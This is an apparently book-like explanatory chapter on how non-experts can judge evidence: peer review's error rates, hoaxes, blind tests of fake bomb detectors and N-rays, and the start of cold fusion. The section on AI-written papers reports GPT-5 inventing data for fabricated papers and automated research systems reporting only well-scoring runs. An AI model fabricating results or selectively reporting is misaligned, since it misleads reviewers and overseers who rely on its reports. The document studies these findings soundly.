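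Training reviewers made little difference. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports, with low confidence in even this small gain, that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7.

These counts may understate what reviewers usually catch. The BMJ reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, so some may not have tried as hard as usual. A reviewer who has found two fatal faults also has little reason to look for a third. But other studies also found that reviewers often miss faults. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an earlier test in which 68% of reviewers failed to realise that the results of a fictitious study did not support its conclusions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real clinical trial reports, in which reviewers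 identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting.

Suppose a referee has a 30% chance of noticing any given major error. If a paper has nine such errors, the referee has only a 4% chance (0.7^9) of missing them all, so almost every referee will find at least one. If the paper has only one, 70% of referees will miss it, and three working independently will all miss it 34% of the time (0.7^3). Peer review is thus much better at stopping work that is careless throughout than careful work with a single fatal mistake.

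### The same paper judged twice

Another way to test referees is to give the same paper to two sets of them. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, chose 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American departments, each from a different well-regarded psychology journal. They replaced the authors and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmission. The journals reviewed nine of the articles and rejected eight, often for "serious methodological flaws".

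The rejections may reflect prejudice against unknown institutions, but Peters and Ceci did not resubmit a comparison group of articles under prestigious names. These journals rejected about 80% of all submissions. If they had rejected articles at random at that rate, they would have rejected at least eight of the nine 44% of the time. So the experiment can't show whether prejudice or chance explains the rejections.

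The main AI conferences peer-review papers as journals do, and one of them, NeurIPS, ran a much larger test in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, the organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two independent committees judge each one.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
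| Disagreement expected if they had chosen at random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Committees agreed even less on which papers were outstanding. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that when two sets of committees reviewed the same submissions in 2021, one set chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common. A prominent slot at a conference should therefore do little to raise an overseer's opinion of a paper.

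Most of this disagreement was probably about merit, not errors. The organisers accepted any paper that either committee wanted unless it had a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four for that reason. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, estimate in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that about half the variation in reviewers' scores reflected individual opinion. They also checked the papers' citations seven years later. Scores had no relation to citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They concluded that the committees were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

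Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly but still choose badly. The warning now applies to AI reviewers too. *APRES* (2026) found that panels of language models agree with each other more than human committees do, but this is an advantage only if the models are not making the same mistakes.

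### Sokal, SCIgen, Bohannon and the "grievance studies" papers

Hoaxes have probably done more than these experiments to shape what the public thinks of peer review, but most of them were poor tests of it. In the most famous, the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in 1996 in *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies that did not use outside referees at the time. The article argued that physical reality is "at bottom a social and linguistic construct". Sokal had filled it with nonsense about physics and mathematics, along with praise for thinkers the editors admired, and he revealed the parody as soon as it appeared. The editors could not judge the physics and did not ask a physicist. Sokal later wrote that the article's acceptance by one journal proved little about cultural studies as a whole.

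In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that produces computer science papers from random phrases. They submitted two of its papers to a conference, which accepted one without review after no referee had responded in time. The students released the program, and other people began using it to lengthen their publication lists. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé searched the literature for SCIgen's characteristic phrases and found 243 papers, of which publishers had retracted or removed only 46. Any computer scientist would recognise a SCIgen paper within a paragraph or two, so the 243 papers are evidence that some venues publish work that no competent person has read. We can learn little from them about what happens when someone does read it. No one knows how many SCIgen papers journals and conferences rejected.

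John Bohannon's test for *Science* in 2013 came closer to an experiment. He sent versions of a fake paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee. The paper claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells and that larger doses worked better, but its graph showed the same effect at every dose. The control cells had not been exposed to the alcohol used to dissolve the chemical, so the alcohol could have caused the whole effect. A layperson who had learned to ask about doses and controls might have caught both faults.

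By the time Bohannon wrote up the results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. About 60% of those decisions came with no sign of review. Of the 106 journals that seemed to review the paper, 70% accepted it. Only 36 submissions drew comments on the paper's scientific problems, and in 16 of those cases the editor accepted it anyway.

Some critics objected that Bohannon had picked weak journals. Many of the journals came from the librarian Jeffrey Beall's list of publishers suspected of taking fees without providing proper review. Of the journals from that list that reached a decision, 82% accepted the paper. The figure was 45% for journals from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which was supposed to list respectable ones. The 45% is more worrying because nobody had chosen those journals for being suspicious. The other main objection was that Bohannon tested no subscription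 journals. Without that comparison, his results cannot show that open-access journals are worse.

Referees reviewed the "grievance studies" hoax papers. In 2017 and 2018 James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose wrote 20 papers for journals in fields such as gender studies, where they thought political fashion had replaced scholarship. One paper drew lessons about rape culture from invented observations of nearly 10,000 dogs in parks in Portland, Oregon. Another reworked part of a chapter of *Mein Kampf* in feminist language. Press inquiries had forced the three to stop by October 2018. By then journals had accepted seven papers, the three had given up on six, and seven were still in progress.

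The hoaxers wanted to show that these fields would accept absurd or morally troubling conclusions if the politics were right. But they couldn't establish that politics was the reason, because they had no control group, such as equally absurd papers with unfashionable conclusions or equally flawed papers in other fields. BMJ reviewers missed about two-thirds of major errors in ordinary medical papers, so the seven acceptances may not be unusual. Some of the hoax papers also relied on fabricated data, and referees in any field tend to trust the data they are given.

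The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz examined the files that the hoaxers released and published an assessment in 2021. He found that papers claiming to have data were accepted more often than those without, and that more influential journals were more likely to reject the papers. The hoaxers also used the referees' comments to rewrite their papers. This makes the acceptances hard to interpret, because a parody that goes through several rounds of serious revision may end up as a fairly normal contribution with a silly premise.

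### Physics papers on which specialists disagreed

The twins Igor and Grichka Bogdanov were well-known presenters of television science programmes in France. They earned doctorates from the University of Burgundy, and in 2001 and 2002 they published several papers about the origin of the universe in physics journals, including *Classical and Quantum Gravity* and *Annals of Physics*. In October 2002 an email began to circulate among physicists, claiming that the brothers had hoaxed physics as Sokal had hoaxed cultural studies. John Baez, who wrote the Crackpot Index, brought the story to a wider audience online. The brothers replied that their papers were serious.

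Physicists had trouble telling whether the papers made sense. One paper states that a Foucault pendulum's plane of swing must line up with the initial singularity, the point from which the universe began. Many physicists who read such passages thought the technical terms did not form an argument. But Roman Jackiw, a distinguished theorist who had examined Igor's thesis, told the *New York Times* that the ideas might make sense. The editors of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* conceded that the paper they had published did not meet the journal's standards. A committee of the French national research agency later concluded that the theses had no scientific value.

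Whether the brothers were sincere doesn't affect the value of their papers, just as Richter's sincerity didn't affect the value of his reactor. But it should worry an overseer that specialists had to ask. No experiment could refute the papers, and theoretical physics has split into such narrow areas that a referee who doesn't understand a passage may assume someone else does. So passing review may mean only that the referees found nothing they were sure was wrong.

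A similar argument broke out in late 2025 over a paper that nobody suspected of being a hoax. The physicist Steve Hsu announced that *Physics Letters B* had published an article of his based on an original idea from OpenAI's AI model GPT-5. It was about whether physicists could modify quantum mechanics without contradicting relativity. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim worked through it and eventually decided that it was wrong. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, quotes Oppenheim's warning about papers that "pass peer review because they look technically correct".

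Commenters under the post still disagreed about the paper after it was published. One argued that the paper claims to establish one thing but uses a criterion for another. A commenter signing as Sabine, who had not read it in detail, thought "nonsense" was too harsh and not what Oppenheim had meant. Another complained that Hsu had explained the AI's role in a separate paper while mentioning only minor uses of AI in the main one. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so the dispute is poor evidence of what AI can now do in physics. It is better evidence about referees, who had approved an argument that at least one specialist rejected on a close reading. An overseer in this position could ask a physicist whether the paper's test fits the claim in its title. That question is much narrower than whether the paper is good, and a second physicist can check the answer more easily.

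### Papers without experiments, reviewed by AI

Submissions are growing faster than the supply of experienced referees. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, and Verma reports that it tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Many reviewers now have chatbots write their reviews. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), a detection company flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another major AI conference, as entirely AI-generated.

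Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested what happens when AI both writes and reviews papers. They had GPT-5 write papers about AI research without running any experiments, inventing the data and graphs it needed. Three other OpenAI models then reviewed each paper. To set the pass mark, the researchers first ran the panel on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions and chose the score that brought the panel's acceptance rate closest to the conference's rate of about 32%. The fabricated papers used five ways of misleading a reader, separately or together.

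| What the AI author did | Papers accepted | Papers on which a reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed very large improvements | 67.0% | 39.5% |
| Compared its method only with convenient rivals | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 31.8% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 30.6% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 51.7% |

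With a slightly lower pass mark, the panel accepted 82% of the papers that claimed very large improvements. The concerns reviewers raised did not reliably affect their scores. One model, o4-mini, gave a passing score to every one of those papers that it had raised a concern about. When Jiang and colleagues told the models to look for fabrication while reviewing, the models raised more concerns but also accepted more papers. The best detector, o3, flagged 82% of fabricated papers and 45% of real ones, so a flag from it less than doubles the odds that a paper is fabricated.

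The experiment ran real submissions through the same panel, which gave it a comparison that most hoaxes lack. But it used no human referees, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) stresses that the 82% is not the acceptance rate of any real conference. The reviewing models are also out of date.

Newer AI reviewers do better at finding errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the papers to 12 AI reviewing systems. The best found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems raised false alarms less than 10% of the time. BMJ reviewers found only about 30%, but the papers and errors were too different for a direct comparison. Given the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage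 points, and two small models trained specially for reviewing found almost nothing. These differences may explain why another test, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), concluded that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that nobody had shown them. If a journal says that an AI has checked a paper, an overseer needs to know which AI it used.

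Even a better reader can't tell from the paper alone that an experiment never took place. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined AI systems that carry out whole research projects, and found that they tended to report the runs that scored well on the final test. An AI auditor that saw only the finished paper could tell flawed projects from sound ones 51% of the time, no better than chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* gives later figures of 54% and 82% for the same line of work. *Position* (2026) proposes that conferences require logs and code from every author and have a reviewer rate whether they match the paper.

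Editors can also talk to the authors. Nihar Shah, who worked on the study of AI research systems, is an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August 2026 he picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to a conversation. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that authors turned up for seven of the papers, and that for three of those they could not answer basic questions such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant. Shah chose papers that were already due for rejection, so the result doesn't show how common this is among papers that get through. But a funder could hold the same conversation before awarding money, and would need much less knowledge to notice that someone can't answer a technical question than to judge the answer.

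### The references nobody checked

Some errors that get past referees take no expertise to find. For example, language models sometimes invent references to papers that do not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for such references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (where authors post papers before review) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They searched for each cited title in large databases and then on Google Scholar.

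A search can miss a real reference because of a typing error or an obscure source, so the researchers measured how often titles could not be found before chatbots became popular, and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences. That month it came to about 12,700 references across the four collections. Assuming the trend continued until December, they estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025. The estimate covers only these four collections, which hold a fraction of the scientific literature, and the method cannot prove that any particular reference is fake.

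Referees removed few of the untraceable references in 2,241 biology preprints that Zhao and colleagues followed into journals, and 85% of those references were still there in the published versions. Journals in the top tenth by influence had fewer untraceable references, but across the broad middle a journal's standing made no clear difference. Fabricated citations also get into the most selective AI conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them in papers at NeurIPS 2025.

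Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so spot checks often miss them. If two references out of 50 are fake, someone who looks up five at random has only a 19% chance of finding either. It is better to check them all, which software can do. A fake reference means that the authors didn't read something they cited, though it does not prove that the paper's main claim is wrong. The absence of fakes proves little, because authors can also cite a real paper for something it does not say, which is much harder to detect.

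### What passing review is worth

We can use the planted-error experiments to roughly estimate the likelihood ratio of peer review. Suppose an unsound paper has one fatal error, each of two referees has a 30% chance of spotting it, and the editor rejects the paper if either does. Then 49% of unsound papers pass (0.7 × 0.7). If 90% of sound papers pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.49, or about 1.8. A third referee would raise it to about 2.6.

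A claim that started at even odds would then have a 65% or 72% chance of being right. That is useful for ordinary work in an established field, where a good share of claims are true to begin with. A claim that started at 1 in 1,000 would still have less than a 0.3% chance.

A journal's selectiveness does not necessarily make its papers more reliable. If it rejects four out of five papers for being dull, and sound and unsound papers are equally likely to be dull, the ratio of sound to unsound papers stays the same. If false claims tend to be more exciting than true ones, that ratio falls.

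Some kinds of review are worth much less. The limits for Bohannon's journals in the table below are based on the generous assumption that these journals would have accepted every sound paper.

| Who passed the paper | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Three independent referees, if the paper has one fatal error | about 2.6 |
| Two independent referees, if the paper has one fatal error | about 1.8 |
| A journal from the open-access directory in Bohannon's test | at most 2.2 |
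| A journal from Beall's list in Bohannon's test | at most 1.2 |
| Any referees, if the authors have invented plausible data | about 1 |
| The 2025 AI panel, if the paper is fabricated and claims very large improvements | about 0.5 |

The last figure is the panel's 32% acceptance rate for real submissions divided by its 67% rate for the fabricated ones. A ratio below 1 means an overseer should be more suspicious of a submission after the panel accepts it, at least when this kind of fabrication is the main worry.

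Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper to other journals. Suppose each journal uses three referees of the kind described above, and so accepts 34% of papers with one fatal error. If the journals decide independently, an author who submits such a paper to five of them in turn has an 88% chance of getting it into one. Nearly every sound paper would get in too, so the likelihood ratio of having passed review somewhere is only about 1.1. Acceptance by a journal that the overseer would have picked in advance is considerably stronger evidence that a paper is sound, especially if it was the first journal the author tried.

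Some journals publish their referees' reports, and a claimant can usually supply them when the journal does not. Even a non-expert can tell from a report whether the referee worked through the central argument or mostly asked for clearer graphs. The reports may also show whether anyone besides the authors has run the code or repeated the experiment, though at most journals no one does so before publication.

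## Testing results without understanding the theory

Referees rarely repeat an experiment, but an overseer can often insist on one. Someone who cannot follow a theory can ask for a prediction that would be unlikely to come true if the theory were false, then check whether it does. If a man says he can sense which of eight closed boxes contains a packet of pills, the overseer can test him without knowing how he claims to do it, because a guess would be right one time in eight. Software can apply a stricter test in mathematics by checking every step of a proof, but claims about the physical world usually need a trial.

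The light and noise on Huemul Island were worthless as a test because the arc produced them with or without fusion. Five conditions make it hard for a false claim to pass:

- Both sides agree beforehand on the prediction, on what counts as success and on how to analyse the results.
- The test is blind, meaning that the people who operate the equipment or read the results do not know the right answer. In a double-blind test, nobody in contact with them knows it either.
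- Someone independent of the claimant runs the test, even if the claimant's own operator handles the device.
- Some trials leave out the supposed cause, for comparison.
- The testers report every trial, including the failures.

Agreeing on the analysis matters because a whole dispute can depend on it. Yvinec's *Testing and Evaluating Results of Research in Mine Action* mentions a 1990 study in which researchers believed they had proved that dowsers can find underground water. A different statistical analysis of the same data showed no effect.

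### Wood in the N-ray laboratory

Blondlot announced his N-rays at the University of Nancy in 1903, and within a year other researchers had published at least 30 papers confirming them. Many skilled physicists elsewhere saw nothing. The rays supposedly made a spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint slightly brighter, and observers judged the change by eye in a dark room. The American physicist Robert W. Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and described what happened in a letter to *Nature*. Hines reprints the letter in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays*.

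Wood could not see the spark's image brighten, and his hosts said his eyes were not sensitive enough. So he asked them to watch the screen and say when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They never got it right, and they reported changes while his hand was still.

Wood next tested an aluminium prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. An observer located the bright bands by moving a thin phosphorescent line across the spectrum. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the observer went on finding the bands in the same places. Wood then asked which way round he had placed the prism. Blondlot and his assistant were wrong all three times, and blamed fatigue. Finally, Wood tested a steel file that was supposed to make a dim clock face clearer when held near the eyes. The clock face seemed just as clear after Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood.

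Wood was an expert in optics, but none of these checks required that expertise. The three wrong answers favour guessing over really seeing the spectrum by about 1,000 to 1. Someone guessing between left and right would get all three wrong one time in eight, but an observer who could see the spectrum, and was right 95% of the time, would do so only once in 8,000. The 30 confirming papers were much weaker evidence than one would expect from 30 papers, because the observers could all share the weakness of knowing what they were supposed to see.

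Blondlot had not agreed to any of this, and he could have called it a trick. Wood proposed a fairer test with two sealed screens that looked identical. One contained wet paper, which was supposed to block the rays, and the other contained dry paper. One person would choose the screen and record the choice, while another took a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place. The test turned out to be unnecessary. According to Hines, the French Academy of Sciences received only one more confirming report in the following years, although Blondlot kept looking for the rays after he retired in 1909.

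### Benveniste's diluted antibodies

In June 1988 *Nature* published a paper by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and colleagues. It reported that an antibody solution still affected white blood cells after being diluted so far that probably no antibody was left. If correct, this would have supported homeopathy. The researchers measured the effect by staining the cells and counting them under a microscope, which left room for judgement.

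*Nature* had asked for replications before it would publish, and laboratories in other countries supplied them. It had also made Benveniste agree to an inspection. The journal's editor, the physicist John Maddox, arrived with Walter Stewart, a chemist who investigated scientific fraud, and the magician James Randi.

The investigators recoded the tubes so that the people counting cells could not tell which ones had contained antibody. Time's *The Water That Lost Its Memory* reports that they wrapped the codes in foil, sealed them in an envelope and stuck it to the ceiling. The effect disappeared in all three runs that had adequate blinding, according to The Skeptic's *Is there antibody there*. The team did not allege fraud, but concluded that the laboratory had made no serious effort to rule out errors such as observer bias.

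Science Frontiers (1988) reported Benveniste's objection that none of the three investigators had experience in immunology. They didn't need it, because they were testing whether his own laboratory could tell the tubes apart without the labels, not judging his theory. His supporters' objection to the small number of runs was stronger, because the effect did not always appear. A real effect that showed up in two runs out of three would still be absent from three in a row about 4% of the time. The Scientist's *Criticism Builds Over Nature Investigation* describes the wider unease about a journal that published a paper and then denounced it within weeks. Later supervised tests, including one for the US Department of Defense, also failed to confirm Benveniste's claims, and they are a better reason to reject them than the *Nature* visit alone.

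### Joseph Newman's energy machine

In 1980 Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, applied for a US patent on a machine that he said put out more energy than it took in. He attributed the extra energy to "gyroscopic particles" in matter. *Newman's Impossible Motor* (Science, 1984) reported that people who had read the theory found it incomprehensible, and that those who had seen the machine described a crude electric motor running on lantern batteries. The Patent Office rejected it as a perpetual motion machine, and Newman sued.

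In *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), two engineers and a physicist with a doctorate testified for Newman that they had begun as sceptics and then watched worn-out batteries recover after powering his machine. Judge Jackson did not think they were lying, but noted that they had few measurements.

The court had ordered Newman to hand over a machine to the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory. Its engineers ignored the theory. They measured the power leaving the batteries and the power reaching a resistor connected to the machine's coil (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986, *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*). They used several kinds of instrument and checked them against each other. In 77 measurements, the output was between 27% and 77% of the input. The highest reading came from a method that overstated the output, and the corrected figure was 67%.

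Before testing the machine, the bureau filed a plan that showed where it would measure the output and that it would ground the machine. Newman did not object. He had insisted on the right to send observers, but none came during the three months of testing. His side first argued at the trial that the grounding and the filters had removed the most important output, some high-frequency spikes of current. The bureau had found that the filters changed the measured input by less than 3%, in Newman's favour. It had not measured the spikes as output, or how long the batteries lasted, so its tests did not cover everything his witnesses described. But Jackson dismissed these late complaints, and IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011) reports that they were also too late on appeal.

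An overseer without a laboratory could have proposed a simpler test by asking Newman to remove the batteries and run the machine on its own output. The patent examiners had pointed out that a machine with surplus output could feed some of it back to itself and run forever.

### The ADE 651 and its relatives

The British businessman Jim McCormick sold the ADE 651 to Iraq and other countries as a detector of explosives and drugs. It was a swivelling antenna on a plastic handle, with a cable to a pouch of cards that supposedly encoded each substance. McCormick charged up to £27,000 per device and claimed it had a range of a kilometre. The device was empty inside. Sutherland (2014) adds in *If Karachi airport used fake bomb detectors, they should have known better* that the cards held shoplifting tags and that the first version was a relabelled novelty golf ball finder. Iraqi forces relied on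 the ADE 651 while bombs were killing hundreds of people in Baghdad.

The antenna turns when the user's hand tilts slightly, which can happen without the user noticing (the ideomotor effect). Skeptic's *Those Damn Magic Sticks* describes a demonstration by an Iraqi general in which a policeman found weapons he could already see. Failures at checkpoints did not discredit the device, because guards expect false alarms from any detector. Some buyers also had a reason not to ask for a test. ASIS International's *Detecting a Fake* (2013) reports that McCormick bribed officials in the countries that bought the device.

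Belgium's Royal Military Academy, where Yvinec works, tested a version in 2010. It was supposed to find drugs as well as explosives, so the testers could safely use cannabis. One person prepared 66 bags, choosing at random whether each held cannabis or paper. A second person carried the bags to the test area without knowing what was in them, and a trained operator judged each one with no time limit. The operator reported drugs in 10 of the 26 bags with cannabis (38%) and 14 of the 40 without (35%), a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. At that ratio, if one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, a car that sets off an alarm has about a one in 9,000 chance of carrying one.

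A Cambridge professor tested the device for the British police, and it was right 3 times out of 25, according to a Guardian report preserved by News Sniffer. A London court convicted McCormick of fraud in April 2013, and he received ten years in prison.

The best documented test was of a similar device, the GT200. Mexico had bought more than 940 of them for between $20 million and $42 million in total. The army had refused an offer of a scientific test, citing the terms of its purchase contract. Then a judge in a drug case ordered a test, which *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) describes in detail.

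In 2011, the GT200 detector was tested in an abandoned ballroom, using eight cardboard boxes, more than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets. Two soldiers trained on the device inspected the room, placed the boxes themselves and signed a statement that the conditions were suitable. In a practice round, the operator watched a colleague hide the pills and bullets, and the GT200 found them four times out of four. Guessing would do that about once in 4,000 attempts. For the real test, one team chose a box by coin tosses, hid the pills and bullets in it, and left before the other team came in to search. The GT200 was right 3 times out of 20, while guessing would average 2.5. Both rounds used the same boxes in the same room, so only the operator's knowledge of the hiding place could explain the difference.

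The soldiers blamed fatigue, as Blondlot's laboratory had a century earlier, along with the stairs and a smell of marijuana from an envelope. One thought the GT200 was picking boxes next to the right one, but the boxes were six metres apart and the device was supposed to be accurate within two metres, according to its manual. The soldiers also swapped roles during the day and so learned some of the results early, which the plan had meant to prevent. But they could not have used those results to predict where the next coin tosses would put the pills.

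Other detectors of this type had similar results:

| Blind test | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MOLE, tested in the United States | 6 of 20 | 5 |
| GT200, tested in Thailand | 4 of 20 | 5 |
| GT200, tested in Mexico | 3 of 20 | 2.5 |
| Coin tosses by the searchers in Mexico | 1 of 20 | 2.5 |

The first result is from the National Institute of Justice's *Double Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System*. In that trial too, the device had scored perfectly while its operator could see the explosive, according to Longreads' *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors*. The manufacturers protested and withdrew the MOLE, but another detector like it soon appeared. When Sandia National Laboratories tested a supposed detector of hidden people, it let the manufacturer choose the operator, which made it harder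 to blame the device's failure on poor handling.

Thailand's prime minister announced the Thai result in February 2010 and stopped further purchases. By then, the security forces had used the GT200 to detain large numbers of suspected insurgents, according to Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2010). The Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* reports that they kept using it after the test. The ADE 651 was still in use two years after McCormick's conviction, according to The Intercept's *This Fake Bomb Detector Is Blamed for Hundreds of Deaths* (2015).

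### How often luck passes a worthless device

A worthless device sometimes does well by chance. Suppose there are four hiding places and 20 trials. The probability of exactly k hits from guessing is

C(20, k) × (1/4)^k × (3/4)^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials are hits. Adding this up from k = 10 to k = 20 gives 1.4%. If 100 companies submit worthless devices and the pass mark is 10, one or two will probably pass.

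A higher pass mark would stop more of them, but it would also reject more devices that are useful without being perfect:

| Hits required in 20 trials | Worthless device passes | Device that is right half the time passes | Device that is right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 59% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 25% | 99% |

It is often better to keep the same pass mark and retest the devices that pass. A worthless device has a 1.4% chance of passing the second time, so it passes both tests about once in 5,200 attempts. Suppose one device of this kind in 1,000 works and is right 80% of the time. One pass has a likelihood ratio of about 72, which raises the probability that a device works from 0.1% to about 7%. A second pass raises it to 84%. These figures are correct only if worthless devices pass by luck alone. If the operator can hear where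 the testers put the explosive, a second pass in the same room is no further evidence that the device works.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer hears about every attempt. A manufacturer who quietly ran the 20-trial test 50 times would have an even chance of getting at least one pass to show to buyers.

In a January 2026 press release, the Florida company BMRT (2026) announced that its detector had found small amounts of two materials at five distances up to 20 kilometres, with 100% accuracy, in a test sponsored by the US government. If each of the ten combinations of material and distance had required a blind choice among eight directions, guessing would get all ten right about once in a billion attempts. But the company did not say how many trials there were, whether any had no target, or whether the operators knew the direction in advance. It quoted a former astronaut's praise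 but did not name the research centre that ran the test. Depending on the missing details, the result could be overwhelming evidence or almost none, so a buyer should ask for the centre's own report.

### Sound ideas that failed their tests

Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the earth goes round the sun. If it does, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the sixteenth century, looked for this shift and found none, which he counted against Copernicus. But his instruments were accurate only to about a sixtieth of a degree. Friedrich Bessel measured the shift of a star in 1838, and it was less than a sixtieth of the smallest shift Tycho could have detected.

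Tycho would have got the same result whether or not the earth moved, so the result should not have changed anyone's estimate of the odds. Before accepting a failure as evidence, an overseer should ask how large an effect the test could have detected. In the table above, a device that is right half the time is far better than guessing, but it still has a 41% chance of getting fewer than 10 hits.

Yvinec describes a more recent misunderstanding. A 2007 report showed that most metal detectors missed many mines, which surprised people who used the detectors every day. The testers wanted to rank the detectors, so they had buried some mines deep enough that even good detectors would miss them. An official who read only the percentages might have thrown out equipment that worked well in normal conditions.

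When one laboratory finds an effect and another does not, the two can work side by side. Wood recommended this for N-rays, citing a dispute over the physicist Henry Rowland's report in the 1870s that a spinning charged disc acts as a weak magnet. Victor Crémieu could not reproduce the effect in Paris, but Harold Pender could in Baltimore. In 1903 they experimented together and found that Rowland was right. Such cooperation is harder to arrange when many laboratories disagree at once, as they did over cold fusion.

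### Claims that are hard to test

Some outcomes are too rare or too slow to test directly. If a part fails once in a million uses, nobody will learn this from a thousand trials. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/n. A thousand such trials therefore show only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million. A claim that a waste store will stay sealed for 10,000 years leaves even less to observe, so the overseer has to rely on people who understand the materials.

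A claimant who designs the test can choose conditions in which a worthless product succeeds, as the Iraqi general did, perhaps without meaning to. The overseer can accept the claimant's wishes about the room or the operator, but should keep control of whatever determines the right answer. In Mexico, the soldiers decided where to put the boxes, and coin tosses determined which one to fill.

A successful test supports the claimed result more than the explanation given for it. In early twentieth-century Germany, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to the questioner's tiny movements and could not answer when the questioner did not know the answer. Prachatai English, a Thai news site, compared Hans to the GT200, a fake bomb detector.

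A method can work even when the explanation for it is wrong. People once drained marshes to prevent malaria because they thought bad air from the marshes caused it. Draining helped because the mosquitoes that spread malaria breed in standing water. A government could sensibly have paid for draining because it reduced cases, but anyone who trusted the theory would have ignored mosquito larvae in a water barrel that smelled clean. A non-expert should therefore ask for a new test whenever someone wants to use a successful method in new conditions.

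Some claims are too dangerous to test directly. Nobody should release a virus to find out whether it can cause a pandemic, or melt down a reactor to see whether its containment building holds. Testers can instead use a harmless substitute or a small model. The Belgian team used cannabis in place of explosives, which was easy to justify because McCormick had said that the device found both. With a virus or a reactor, only a specialist can judge whether the substitute behaves enough like the real thing, so the overseer again has to choose which specialist to believe.

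## Cold fusion, checked date by date

In March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a glass jar. Fleischmann was a distinguished electrochemist. Over the next eight months a state legislature, a committee of Congress and the US Department of Energy had to decide whether to pay for more work. The apparatus was cheap and laboratories around the world tried to copy it, so these overseers had almost every kind of check available, though not all of them in time for their decisions.

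### 23 March: the press conference

The jar held a palladium rod surrounded by platinum wire, immersed in heavy water. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. An electric current drove deuterium into the palladium, which readily absorbs hydrogen. Pons and Fleischmann said that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal and giving off four times as much heat as the current supplied. The university promised in its press release that the discovery would be "relatively easy to make into a usable technology" (quoted in the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research*, 1989, the report of a panel that the Department of Energy set up that spring).

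A minister who wanted advice that day had no paper to give a specialist. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, some researchers worked out the size of the cell from newspaper photographs, and a Caltech group at first guessed one of the ingredients wrong. Fleischmann's reputation was good evidence that he could run an electrochemical cell, but weaker evidence about fusion, which belongs to nuclear physics.

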